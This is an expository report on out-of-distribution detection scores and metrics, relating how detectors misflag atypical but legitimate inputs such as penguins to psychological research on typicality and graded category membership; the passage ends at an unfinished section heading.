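# Atypical but legitimate examples and their effect on out-of-distribution detection

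## What detectors measure and why unusual examples are a problem

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different population than the one a machine-learning model learned from. For example, a program trained only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. An OOD detector is an extra component that computes a number, the OOD score, for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The system can then withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

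Some unusual inputs still belong to the categories a system is meant to recognize. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, borrow the standard example from cognitive science, in which doves and sparrows are typical birds and penguins are atypical. Typicality is how representative an item is of its category. Category membership is whether, or to what degree, the item belongs to the category, and experiments with people show that the two can differ. A penguin has flippers and cannot fly, but it is fully a bird, so a bird-recognition system that rejects it as out-of-distribution has made a mistake.

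*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used 14,427 skin cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Dermatologists diagnosed 225 conditions in these cases, but only 26 conditions had at least 100 cases each. Those 26 made up around 80% of the cases. The other 199 formed a long tail, meaning many rare classes with few examples each, and some had only one case. The researchers called the 26 common conditions inliers and the 199 rare ones outliers.

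A condition with 100 cases therefore counts as known and one with 99 counts as an outlier, although a dermatologist could name either. That cutoff suits the researchers' purpose, since they wanted the system to refer rare cases to a clinician instead of guessing. But "outlier" here means that there were too few photographs of the condition. A clinic might build its classifier to cover one of these rare conditions, with thirty training pictures of it. A new patient with that condition belongs to the population the system is for, so flagging the patient's picture would be a false alarm, though it would count as a correct detection in the benchmark.

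This report defines its terms by the system's purpose. In-distribution inputs come from the population that developers trained the system to handle, including its rare parts. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which this report calls "foreign", come from a different population. An atypical but legitimate example is unusual for its category but still belongs to it.

### Four kinds of input that can get similar scores

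For a bird classifier, a robin on a lawn is a typical example, a penguin is an atypical one, and a photograph of a toaster is foreign. Data can also be damaged. A photograph of a robin is corrupted if camera noise nearly hides the bird, and a clear photograph of a robin is mislabelled if its label is "owl". A running system receives no labels, so mislabelling does harm earlier, when engineers use the data to build the classifier and the detector.

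In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) built sets of images to match these distinctions. They ranked images by a consistency score, which estimates how well models classify an image when they have trained without it, and took the highest scorers as typical and the lowest as atypical. They made corrupted images by adding random noise and mislabelled images by drawing labels at random, and they included foreign images and pure static as further categories. Each set had 250 training examples. The construction needed no human annotation, so nothing guarantees that the lowest-scoring images are correctly labelled, and some of the "atypical" ones may be errors that were already in the dataset.

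It matters whether an example is atypical or noisy because the remedies differ. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) describes atypical examples as points from sparsely populated regions of the input space, where the model has too little evidence and more examples would help. In a noisy example, the relationship between input and label is corrupted, so more data of the same sort will not help. Standard probabilistic methods assign high uncertainty to both. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research on memorisation, that methods that suppress noise can also discard the valid rare cases needed to treat small groups fairly.

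The same problem arises when evaluating a model's outputs. An evaluator, human or automatic, compares a model's answer with what correct answers usually look like, so a correct but unusual answer can score as low as a wrong one. For example, a valid translation may share few words with the reference translation. Input detection and error detection have been closely linked from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's confidence both to predict its mistakes and to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Low confidence could indicate either of these, or that the classifier was right about an unusual example.

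### From picture to probabilities

Most detectors use numbers computed by an existing classifier. The classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values. Its layers transform this grid, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called the features (512 of them in one common small network). Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, but does not require them to preserve any other information. *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, gives the example of a classifier of jungle, desert and snow scenes. Its features might keep little beyond average colour, in which case they would not distinguish a picture of a white house from one of snow.

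The final layer combines the features into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can take any value. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Suppose a classifier has three classes, bird, fish and dog. A robin produces logits of 8, 1 and 0, so softmax gives bird a probability of 0.999. A penguin, with its flippers and torpedo shape, produces logits of 2, 1 and −1, so bird gets 0.71 and fish gets 0.26. The classifier still classifies the penguin correctly, but with much lower confidence. A toaster might produce the same logits as the penguin, in which case no score that depends on logits alone could distinguish them.

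### Five families of score

The formulas below all run in one direction: a higher value means more foreign. Published papers often flip the sign.

Maximum softmax probability is the oldest of the deep-learning scores and still the usual baseline. The detector takes the probability of the winning class and puts a minus sign in front:

$$s(x) = -\max_i p_i$$

A classifier's confidence score measures how undecided it is among the classes it has, rather than whether the input belongs to any of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They still defended the score because foreign inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones, even if the percentages mean little on their own. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give examples where confidence and typicality differ. A comic-book drawing of a hog may be well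 represented in training and still get low confidence because two labels fit it. A toy hog may get high confidence even though the training data contained nothing similar.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before softmax has normalised them:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i}$$

Energy measures how large the class scores are overall. Softmax discards this information, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the invented classifier, logits of 4, −3 and −4 give the same probability as the robin's, 0.999, but the energy is −4.0 against the robin's −8.0. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which an ordinary photograph and a foreign picture of a house number have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy can therefore catch a foreign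 input even when the classifier is confident about it. It helps less with the penguin, whose energy of −2.3 is higher (more foreign) than that of either confident input to the invented classifier.

Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits and works with the features. The detector computes the average feature vector of each class, $\mu_c$, and measures how far the new input's features $z$ lie from the nearest average:

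$$D(x) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes, so that a deviation counts for less in a direction where training images differ a lot. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the method in a fuller form, with a small adjustment to the input and a weighted combination of several layers. Each class average is what cognitive scientists call a prototype, a summary of a category's central features. The score measures distance from the nearest prototype, and an atypical bird such as a penguin is, almost by definition, far from the average bird.

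Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the *atypicality* of an input as $-\max_c \log P(x \mid c)$, the negative log of its probability under the class that fits it best. They estimate this by fitting a Gaussian to each class's features, with the same $\Sigma$ for every class. The log of a Gaussian density is minus half the Mahalanobis distance above, plus a constant, so on the same features their atypicality is $\tfrac{1}{2}D(x)$ plus a constant. The two measures therefore rank every input in the same order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take a high value as a sign that an input is rare, and they point out that in-distribution groups can have high values too. People who build OOD detectors take it as a sign that the input is from outside the distribution. We can't tell from the value alone which interpretation is right.

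Nearest-neighbour distance drops the averages and compares the input with individual training examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all feature vectors to length one, sort the training examples by their distance from the new input, and take the distance to the $k$-th in line:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The score measures whether at least $k$ known examples are nearby. This seems to suit penguins better, because a new penguin can be close to known penguins however far it is from the average bird. But the benefit depends on $k$. Sun and colleagues chose $k = 50$ for a dataset with ten classes and $k = 200$ for one with a hundred. If $k = 50$ and the training set contains only thirty penguins, a new penguin's fiftieth-nearest neighbour can't be a penguin, and the distance to it may be much larger.

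Likelihood-based detectors use a different sort of network, a generative model, which learns to assign a probability density $p(x)$ to whole inputs:

$$s(x) = -\log p(x)$$

A likelihood-based score measures how improbable an input is under the model. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that, for several pairs of datasets, models gave higher likelihood to out-of-distribution inputs than to in-distribution ones. A model trained on celebrity faces, for example, gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers. This contradicted the long-held assumption that in-distribution inputs lie where the density is high. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attributed the result to a mismatch between where a distribution's samples usually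 fall and where its density peaks. "Typicality" in that title is a term from information theory, unrelated to the sense in which a robin is a typical bird.

Language models make the likelihood approach easy to apply to text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored news articles this way, each within a prompt asking for its category. A report that Delta Air Lines was preparing for bankruptcy scored 171.50, among the most typical 1% of prompts. A tennis story about a Houston man nicknamed Mattress Mack scored 353.45, near the 95th percentile. Both are real news stories with a correct category.

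Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that every one of these families measures a proxy for whether an input is foreign. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label to give, feature scores measure distance in a space trained for another task, and $p(x)$ differs from the probability that $x$ is foreign. They group energy with softmax confidence, but Liu and colleagues argue that energy, unlike softmax confidence, tracks the density of the inputs. Even if it does, energy can still flag the penguin as foreign, because rare but legitimate examples also have low density. Of these families, confidence scores lose the most accuracy when the classifier mislabels the legitimate inputs, according to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a comparison of 56 models.

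*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure, which changes the training instead of the score. The model also trains on sample outliers, and in the classifier version it learns to assign every class equal probability when it sees one. Guha Roy and colleagues used a related method with rare skin conditions as the sample outliers, so their model learned to flag rare conditions.

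### Thresholds and error rates

Someone must choose a threshold to turn a detector's score into a decision. The detector can then make a false alarm, where it flags a legitimate input, or a missed detection, where it accepts a foreign one. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports results for ODIN, a refined softmax detector, on a classifier of ten kinds of everyday object (the CIFAR-10 dataset). With the threshold set to accept 95% of legitimate images, ODIN missed 4% of the images in one foreign dataset, 11% in a second and 51% in a third, which consisted of house numbers. Resetting the threshold using a separate sample of foreign images reduced misses on the house numbers to 17% but raised false alarms from 5% to nearly 20%.

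Sun and colleagues follow the usual convention of accepting 95% of legitimate inputs. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% in advance, but it doesn't determine which inputs make up that 5%. Suppose a test set has 10,000 legitimate bird pictures, including 100 penguins. The threshold rejects the 500 pictures with the highest scores. All 100 penguins can be among them, and the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%.

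AUROC, the most widely reported summary, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more foreign than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC can also be high when a detector fails on every penguin. If penguins make up 1% of the in-distribution inputs, and the detector ranks every penguin as more foreign than every toaster but gets everything else right, its AUROC is 0.99.

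The other common figure, FPR95, is easy to misread. Researchers usually treat in-distribution as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepted. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues report that the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% on one classifier. This means that the detector accepted fewer OOD images, but it still rejected about 5% of legitimate ones.

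Some papers use the opposite convention. Hendrycks and colleagues treat foreign inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of legitimate inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the foreign ones. Their 34.9% for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the detector flags about a third of the legitimate pictures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that these are two different metrics with the same name, and that some papers never state which class they count as positive. In the following sections, FPR95 treats legitimate inputs as positive, and "false alarm" always means a flagged legitimate case.

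The test data can mislead too. Researchers often tune a detector's settings on sample foreign images and then test it on other images from the same foreign dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) objects that this test only rules out memorising single images. A detector that has learned to recognise that dataset rather than novelty will still pass perfectly.

### New classes and new appearances

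An input can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, it belongs to a class the model never learned, like the aeroplane shown to the cat-and-dog program, so no available label is correct. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance has changed, as in a cartoon of a cat or an X-ray from another hospital's machine, and the correct label is still available. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that for many covariate shifts, people would rather have the model handle the input than have a detector flag it.

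Benchmarks vary in how well they separate new classes from changes in style. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used test suite, "near" out-of-distribution datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while "far" ones also differ obviously in style. A detector can therefore do well on the far datasets by responding to style alone. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a "full-spectrum" test, which counts familiar classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution and penalizes a detector for flagging them.

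A penguin need not involve either shift. If penguins were in the training population at their normal rate, seeing another one doesn't mean that anything has changed. Li, Lu and colleagues make this distinction between OOD detection and anomaly detection. Anomaly detection looks for inputs that stand out from the rest, and may find only low-density regions of the training distribution.

The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples is hard to draw in borderline cases because it depends on how people define the classes. CIFAR-10 has the classes "automobile" and "truck". *OpenOOD* uses a related dataset, CIFAR-100, as near-out-of-distribution data for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 has a class called "pickup truck". In ordinary English a pickup is a fairly typical truck, but the benchmark counts it as out-of-distribution, so a detector that accepts it scores lower.

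## Experiments with people on typicality and category membership

Whether a pickup counts as a truck depends on how people use the word "truck", and psychologists have collected data on questions like this since the early 1970s. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) argue against an older view that a short list of features defines each category. On that view, anything with all the features is a member, anything else is not, and no member belongs more than any other. The category of even numbers works this way. If "bird" did too, a detector would only have to find the defining features, and a penguin would be no harder to classify than a robin.

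### Rosch's ratings and response times

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested whether everyday categories have "internal structure", meaning that their members differ in typicality. In a 1973 study, people rated six items from each of eight categories, and the ratings predicted how long people took to judge sentences such as "A robin is a bird". Medin and Rips explain in *Concepts and Categories* that such response times mattered because a leading theory, in its original form, could not account for them. The theory held that memory stores concepts in a hierarchy, with "canary" one step below "bird" and "bird" one step below "animal", and that people check a sentence by moving along the steps. Finches and ostriches are both one step from "bird", so the theory gave no reason why people should confirm "A finch is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird".

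In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) collected ratings on a larger scale by having 209 students rate 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including bird, fruit, furniture and weapon. The ratings ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The instructions gave the example that a German shepherd is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which you would rather own.

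The average ratings were very stable. When Rosch split the students at random, the averages from the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), and averages from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. Six categories had also appeared in the 1973 study, and each category's original six items kept the same order when mixed with dozens of others. Averages over a hundred people can agree this well even if individuals differ widely, so two students might still rate a penguin differently. Students agreed most about the best examples, and in nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the top item a 1.

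The instructions were to use 7, the bottom of the scale, for an item that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". A rating of 7 therefore doesn't show whether a student thought the item was a genuine but odd member or not a member. This matters because the lists included some doubtful members. Among the items that Rosch and Mervis later took from these ratings, the lowest-ranked piece of furniture was a telephone, the lowest-ranked vehicle an elevator and the lowest-ranked weapon a screwdriver.

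Rosch was aware of the difficulty and checked for it in her next experiments. Participants saw pairs of words or pictures and decided as fast as they could whether the two matched. Sometimes they were given the category name two seconds beforehand. In earlier work with colours, giving the name first had sped up responses to good examples and slowed responses to poor ones, and Rosch found a very similar effect for everyday objects. A separate experiment tested whether this happened only because people did not count the poor examples as members. Rosch concluded that this was not the explanation, but conceded that the poor examples were closer to other categories than the good ones were. She thought this was a necessary feature of real categories rather than a result of which items she picked.

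### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis then asked what makes an item typical. They took their answer from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suggested that the things a word refers to may have no single feature in common, and may overlap in various ways as the members of a family do. To measure the overlap, they gave 400 students the names of everyday objects and 90 seconds per object to list its attributes. There were 120 objects, twenty in each of six categories. Each attribute got a weight equal to the number of objects in the category that had it, and an object's family resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes:

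$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n_a$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of attributes of object $x$, and $n_a$ is the number of the category's twenty objects that have attribute $a$. If twelve of the twenty vehicles have wheels, having wheels adds 12 to each of their scores. An attribute that only an elevator has adds 1 to the elevator's score.

Within each category, the correlation between the ranking by this score and the ranking by typicality was between 0.84 (vegetables) and 0.94 (weapons). Using the logarithm of each weight hardly changed the result. Students listed about as many attributes for atypical objects as for typical ones, but fewer other members of the category shared the atypical objects' attributes.

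The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For fruit the numbers were 16 and none. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all twenty members, and that attribute was often useless as a definition ("you eat it", for fruit). Rosch and Mervis report that people who heard this result tended to insist that common features must exist, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. They attribute this to people thinking of the best examples when they hear a category name, since those examples do share many features.

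In a related study, people rated the similarity of every pair of items in a category, and a program placed the items in a space so that similar ones lay close together. Items with high family resemblance lay near the centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. Atypical members therefore lay towards the edge, and distance from the centre is roughly what the Mahalanobis score measures in a classifier's features. But each space included only the category's name and the items on its own list, so it can be used to identify unusual pieces of furniture, for example, but not to find the boundary of the furniture category.

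These findings are correlational, because experimenters can't randomly assign features to real objects such as chairs and telephones. Rosch and Mervis therefore also invented categories of letter strings, where they controlled which strings shared letters. Participants learned strings with more family resemblance more easily, identified them faster and rated them as more typical. This is better evidence than the correlations that overlap produces typicality, though the result may not carry over to natural categories such as birds.

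### Borderline cases and graded membership

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked about membership directly. Thirty Princeton students answered yes or no to 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, then answered them all again some weeks later. A different group of 24 students rated how typical each item was. This design avoids the problem with Rosch's scale because typicality and membership were separate questions for separate people.

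The students agreed with each other and gave the same answer both times when an item was highly typical of a category, such as a chair as furniture, or unrelated to it, such as a cucumber. They disagreed with each other, and often with their own earlier answers, about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends. Hampton reports in *Concepts as Prototypes* that people changed their minds about such items up to 25% of the time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, which have no clear boundary between members and non-members.

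Graded membership gives each item a degree of membership, $M$, from 0 for a clear non-member to 1 for a clear member. Researchers commonly estimate $M$ by the share of people who say the item belongs to the category. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, warns against taking this share too literally. If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, each person may be unsure and say yes six times out of ten, or 60% may firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it.

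The second session helps to decide between these explanations. Suppose an item splits people evenly. If everyone answered at random, half of them would change their answer the second time, and if everyone had a settled opinion, nobody would. The maximum of about 25% lies between the two. Hampton also interprets the data as a mixture of individual uncertainty and stable differences between people.

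### Even numbers, and whether penguins are fully birds

Low typicality is not a reliable sign of partial membership. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed this by asking people for ratings in categories with exact definitions. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, summarises the result by noting that people rate 34 as a poorer example of an even number than 2, though it is just as even. Because people give graded ratings even in these categories, graded ratings of birds are no evidence that being a bird comes in degrees.

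Kalish asked 19 students to judge both typicality and category membership for the same items. The response scale had separate end boxes for "not at all a bird" and "completely a bird", with seven graded steps between them. For the category "female", about 80% of the membership answers used an end box, compared with 46% of the typicality answers, so the students could tell the questions apart. But for the penguin, 40% of membership answers fell on the graded steps, against fewer than 10% for the hummingbird.

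This result is inconvenient for anyone who uses the penguin as the standard example of an unusual but full member. I would not rely on it too heavily, because 40% of the sample is only about eight people, and Kalish could not rule out that the students' sense of typicality had influenced their answers about membership. The form of the question also matters. Hampton assumes that almost everyone asked whether a penguin is a bird says yes, and that could be true even if some people choose the middle of a scale when a researcher offers them one.

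### One process or two

Osherson and Smith (1997), in *On typicality and vagueness*, argue that typicality and degree of membership are different functions and that different mental processes underlie them. Their simplest argument is that robins and penguins both have a degree of membership of 1 in "bird", but robins are more typical, so the two functions cannot be the same.

They also argue that typicality has no upper limit, whereas degree of membership cannot exceed 1. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple. If it is also round and shiny, it is a still better example of a round, shiny, red apple, and more adjectives can always be added. Typicality in categories such as "bully" also has no limit, because a more hateful person is always a more typical bully.

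Kamp and Partee (1995) reached a similar conclusion from logic. In the best-known fuzzy logic, two statements joined by "and" are together only as true as the less true one. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, "he is tall and he is not tall" is therefore half true, though it should be false. Kamp and Partee instead consider every acceptable way of drawing a sharp line between tall and not tall. The contradiction is false wherever the line is drawn, so it is simply false. A man's degree of tallness is the share of acceptable lines that place him among the tall. If lines between 170 and 180 cm are acceptable, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2. But every acceptable line places both the robin and the penguin among the birds, so this method cannot explain why the robin is more typical, and typicality needs a separate explanation.

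Hampton accepts that typicality and category membership are different functions but denies that they require two processes. Hampton gives the example of a piano. Any two notes near the top of the keyboard are both clearly high, but one is higher than the other, and both judgments depend on pitch.

Hampton objects that the edges of Kamp and Partee's borderline region are themselves vague, and that their method needs an ordering of the borderline cases. Height gives such an ordering for tall men, but no measure that simple explains why people accept tomatoes and avocados as fruit more often than pumpkins or olives. Hampton thinks the only plausible source of that ordering is similarity to the prototype, which Kamp and Partee wanted to leave out.

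### The threshold model

Hampton's threshold model makes both judgments depend on a single quantity, the similarity $S$ between an item and the category:

$$T = t(S), \qquad M = \Phi\left(\frac{S-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Typicality $T$ keeps rising with similarity. Membership $M$ follows the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The boundary $\theta$ is the similarity at which half of the answers are yes. The spread $\sigma$ measures how much the boundary varies between people and between occasions, so $M$ is the chance that an item's similarity exceeds the boundary on a given occasion. The model applies whether people compare an item with a prototype or with remembered exemplars.

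Suppose the boundary for "bird" is at a similarity of 4 and the spread is 0.5. A robin has a similarity of 9, a penguin 6 and a bat 3. The penguin is four spreads above the boundary and the bat two spreads below it.

| Item | Similarity to "bird" | Degree of membership | Detector cutoff at 7 | Detector cutoff at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 9 | 1.00000 | accepted | accepted |
| Penguin | 6 | 0.99997 | rejected | accepted |
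| Bat | 3 | 0.023 | rejected | rejected |

A detector with its cutoff at 7 rejects both the penguin and the bat. Its similarity scores are good, and lowering the cutoff to 5 would accept the penguin while still rejecting the bat. But the usual way of choosing a cutoff ignores the category boundary. The convention is to accept 95% of the legitimate pictures, so if 95% of them have a similarity above 7, the cutoff is 7 whether the category ends at 4 or at 6.9.

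With the normal curve, the penguin's membership is very slightly below the robin's, and both are below 1. Hampton considers this a problem because people would not accept that robins are not fully birds, or that mountains are very slightly furniture because mountains and furniture are both physical objects. He therefore offers another S-shaped curve that reaches exactly 0 and 1. If this curve rises from 0 at a similarity of 3 to 1 at a similarity of 5, an item at 4.5 has a membership of 0.875, the penguin has exactly 1 and the bat has exactly 0.

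### How well the model fits

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 categories to test whether similarity drives judgments of both typicality and category membership. If it does, the share of people who accept an item as a category member should rise steadily with the item's typicality. It mostly did, with a raw correlation of 0.89. After Hampton adjusted for differences between the category lists, the model's predictions correlated with the observed shares at 0.927, accounting for 86% of the variation.

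Some of that success was easy to achieve, since any theory would predict that people find a car an atypical animal and also deny that it is one. In a harder test, limited to the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted as category members, the correlation was still 0.85.

Birds fitted best, at 0.98 among the borderline items. The plot for birds also had a clear gap in typicality between the items people accepted and those they rejected, so a single cutoff in the gap would sort them correctly. Fish were among the worst, at 0.68. Fish items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 out of 10 had acceptance rates from 0.2 to 0.9, so no typicality cutoff can sort them correctly.

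Hampton found 36 items, 7.5% of the total, that lay far from the curve. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. Whales pose a different problem for a detector than penguins do. Lowering the cutoff lets the detector accept penguins as birds, but a cutoff low enough to accept the oddest fish may also accept whales, which may resemble typical fish more than those fish do.

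To find out what set the outliers apart, Hampton asked 20 students at the University of Chicago about each item. People tended to accept an item as a member more often than its typicality predicted if it was unfamiliar or was a member "only technically speaking". They accepted it less often than predicted if it was technically not a member, or if it was a part or associated property of a member, such as orange juice for the category of fruit. Typicality and these four answers together accounted for 81% of the variation among the 324 borderline items, but some reliable variation remained unexplained.

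### The objection from hidden properties

Whales look like fish but are mammals, so resemblance may be the wrong thing to measure. According to psychological essentialism, people believe that something hidden, such as an animal's ancestry or internal make-up, determines what the animal is, and its appearance is only evidence of that. A doctor reasons similarly when choosing the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, even if the patient isn't a textbook case.

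Rips (1989) looked for cases where similarity and category judgments differ. Hampton (1998) describes one of his experiments, in which people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such questions, 69% judged the object more similar to the category with the fixed size, like the quarter, but 63% put it in the category with the variable size, like the pizza. Hampton replies that each category can have its own boundary, so an object may need to be very similar to a quarter to count as one, while pizzas can vary more. If that is right, the results are compatible with the threshold model, but a detector that applies one similarity cutoff to every class will be too strict for the variable ones.

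In a second experiment, participants read about a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something like an insect. They judged the changed creature more similar to an insect and more typical of one, but more likely to be a bird. When the same change was a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Different boundaries cannot explain this reversal, because only the cause of the change differed. Hampton criticises the method because each person answered all three questions together and may have felt odd giving the same answer every time. He still accepts that stories like this one appear to break the usual link between typicality and membership.

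Keil (1989) used stories in which surgery changes an animal's appearance. In a version that Kalish reprints, doctors give a horse black and white stripes, cut off its mane and train it to live in the wild, until it looks just like a zebra. According to Kalish, the work of Keil and Rips shows that such changes can affect an animal's typicality without changing the category people assign it to. Keil also found that children rely less on surface resemblance and more on deeper properties as they get older, and that even fairly young children understand that an animal's parents determine its species.

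Other results count against strict essentialism, since ancestry evidently matters to people but doesn't always determine how they classify things. In a 1995 study, Hampton described an offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants said the animal was really a zebra, and only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was an orange if it looked and tasted like a lemon. Kalish also asked students about altered animals like those used by Keil and Rips, and the students gave more in-between membership answers for them than for the category "female".

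Hampton reconciles these findings by arguing that similarity includes more than appearance. A prototype can include facts about an animal's parents or insides, and people may give those attributes more weight when they decide membership than when they rate typicality. Rips objects that a theory with freely adjustable weights can fit any data. Hampton replies that the theory is still limited, because adding up weighted attributes and applying a cutoff cannot reproduce every possible rule. He knew of no direct evidence that natural categories fall outside this limit, so the dispute remains open.

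On either account, category membership can depend on information that isn't visible. A detector that works from photographs has no information about the striped horse's parents, and changing the cutoff won't add any.

### Ideals, frequency and averages

Typicality ratings also depend on more than resemblance to the average member. Barsalou (1985) found that ideals affect ratings even in ordinary categories such as vehicles and weapons, where people rate an item as more typical if it does its job well. In categories built around an ideal, the best example may be an extreme one. If people rate higher piano notes as more typical "high notes", as Hampton supposes they would, the top note on the keyboard is the best example. A detector that measured distance from the average high note would rate that note as one of the most out-of-distribution.

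Barsalou also found that people rate an item as more typical when they come across it more often as a member of the category. Hampton's outliers fit this finding. Lampreys, sinkholes and sampans (a kind of boat) had lower typicality than their acceptance rates would suggest, probably because few students knew much about them. A low typicality rating can therefore mean that an item is unlike other members, or only that the raters seldom come across it.

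Rips and Collins (1993) asked people to judge a group of schoolchildren and their fathers, in which most heights clustered around either a child's or an adult's and hardly anyone was of average height. People rated someone of the group's average height as more typical of the group than someone in either cluster, but less likely to belong to it. A prototype computed as an average can likewise fall in an empty region between two common kinds of member.

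### From words to individual cases

Most of these experiments used the names of kinds. A student who rates "penguin" draws on everything they know about penguins in general, while a detector has to score a single photograph, which may show a penguin from behind in fog. Hampton notes that classifying individuals by similarity needs a different treatment from classifying kinds. Ratings of words can show that typicality varies among clear members and that people roughly agree on the ranking, but they cannot supply a cutoff for an image detector, because a seven-point rating and a distance between feature vectors have no common unit.

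These experiments do not settle who is right about membership. In Hampton's follow-up, some students called sharks, stingrays and seahorses fish "only technically speaking", while others said they were technically not fish. The instructions used the kangaroo as an example of something that might technically not be a mammal. Hampton later learned that marsupials are mammals, and none of the participants had mentioned the error. Some philosophers hold that the true boundary of a concept can be perfectly sharp even though speakers grasp it only partly, just as rivers have definite lengths that people guess badly. For a working system, a biologist or a written specification may be a better authority on membership than a poll.

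Rosch warned in 1978 that typicality effects do not show that the mind stores prototypes, and she doubted that it does. Models that store individual examples instead of prototypes predict many of the same effects.

Rosch and Mervis ran one experiment that comes closer to a detector's task. They chose fifteen pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, ranging from the best example they could find to the worst one that was still clearly a member. Thirty-two students rated the pictures for typicality, and 150 others listed the attributes of the objects shown. The typicality ranking and the ranking based on attributes correlated at between 0.69 for lamps and 0.94 for cars. Since every picture showed a member of its category, a detector would have been wrong to reject even the lowest-rated cars.

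## Prototype and exemplar models tested on pictures and words

A person who recognises an odd-looking car as a car is presumably comparing it with something in memory. Psychologists have two main kinds of mathematical model for this comparison. In a prototype model, the person compares the new car with a summary of cars in general, while in an exemplar model they compare it with individual cars they have seen before. The choice of model can matter a great deal for unusual members of a category, such as penguins among birds.

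### The prototype model

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, write both kinds of model in the same notation. Each item is a point $y$ in a space of features. The prototype of a category $C$ is the average $\mu_C$ of its members, and an item's similarity to the category falls exponentially with its distance $d$ from that average:

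$$S(y,C) = e^{-d(y,\,\mu_C)}$$

The chance that a person picks a category is its share of the item's similarity to all the categories on offer:

$$P(C \mid y) = \frac{S(y,C)^{\gamma}}{\sum_K S(y,K)^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly people favor the more similar category. If an item has a similarity of 0.4 to "bird" and 0.2 to "fish", people pick "bird" 67% of the time when $\gamma$ is 1 and 89% of the time when it is 3.

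### The context model

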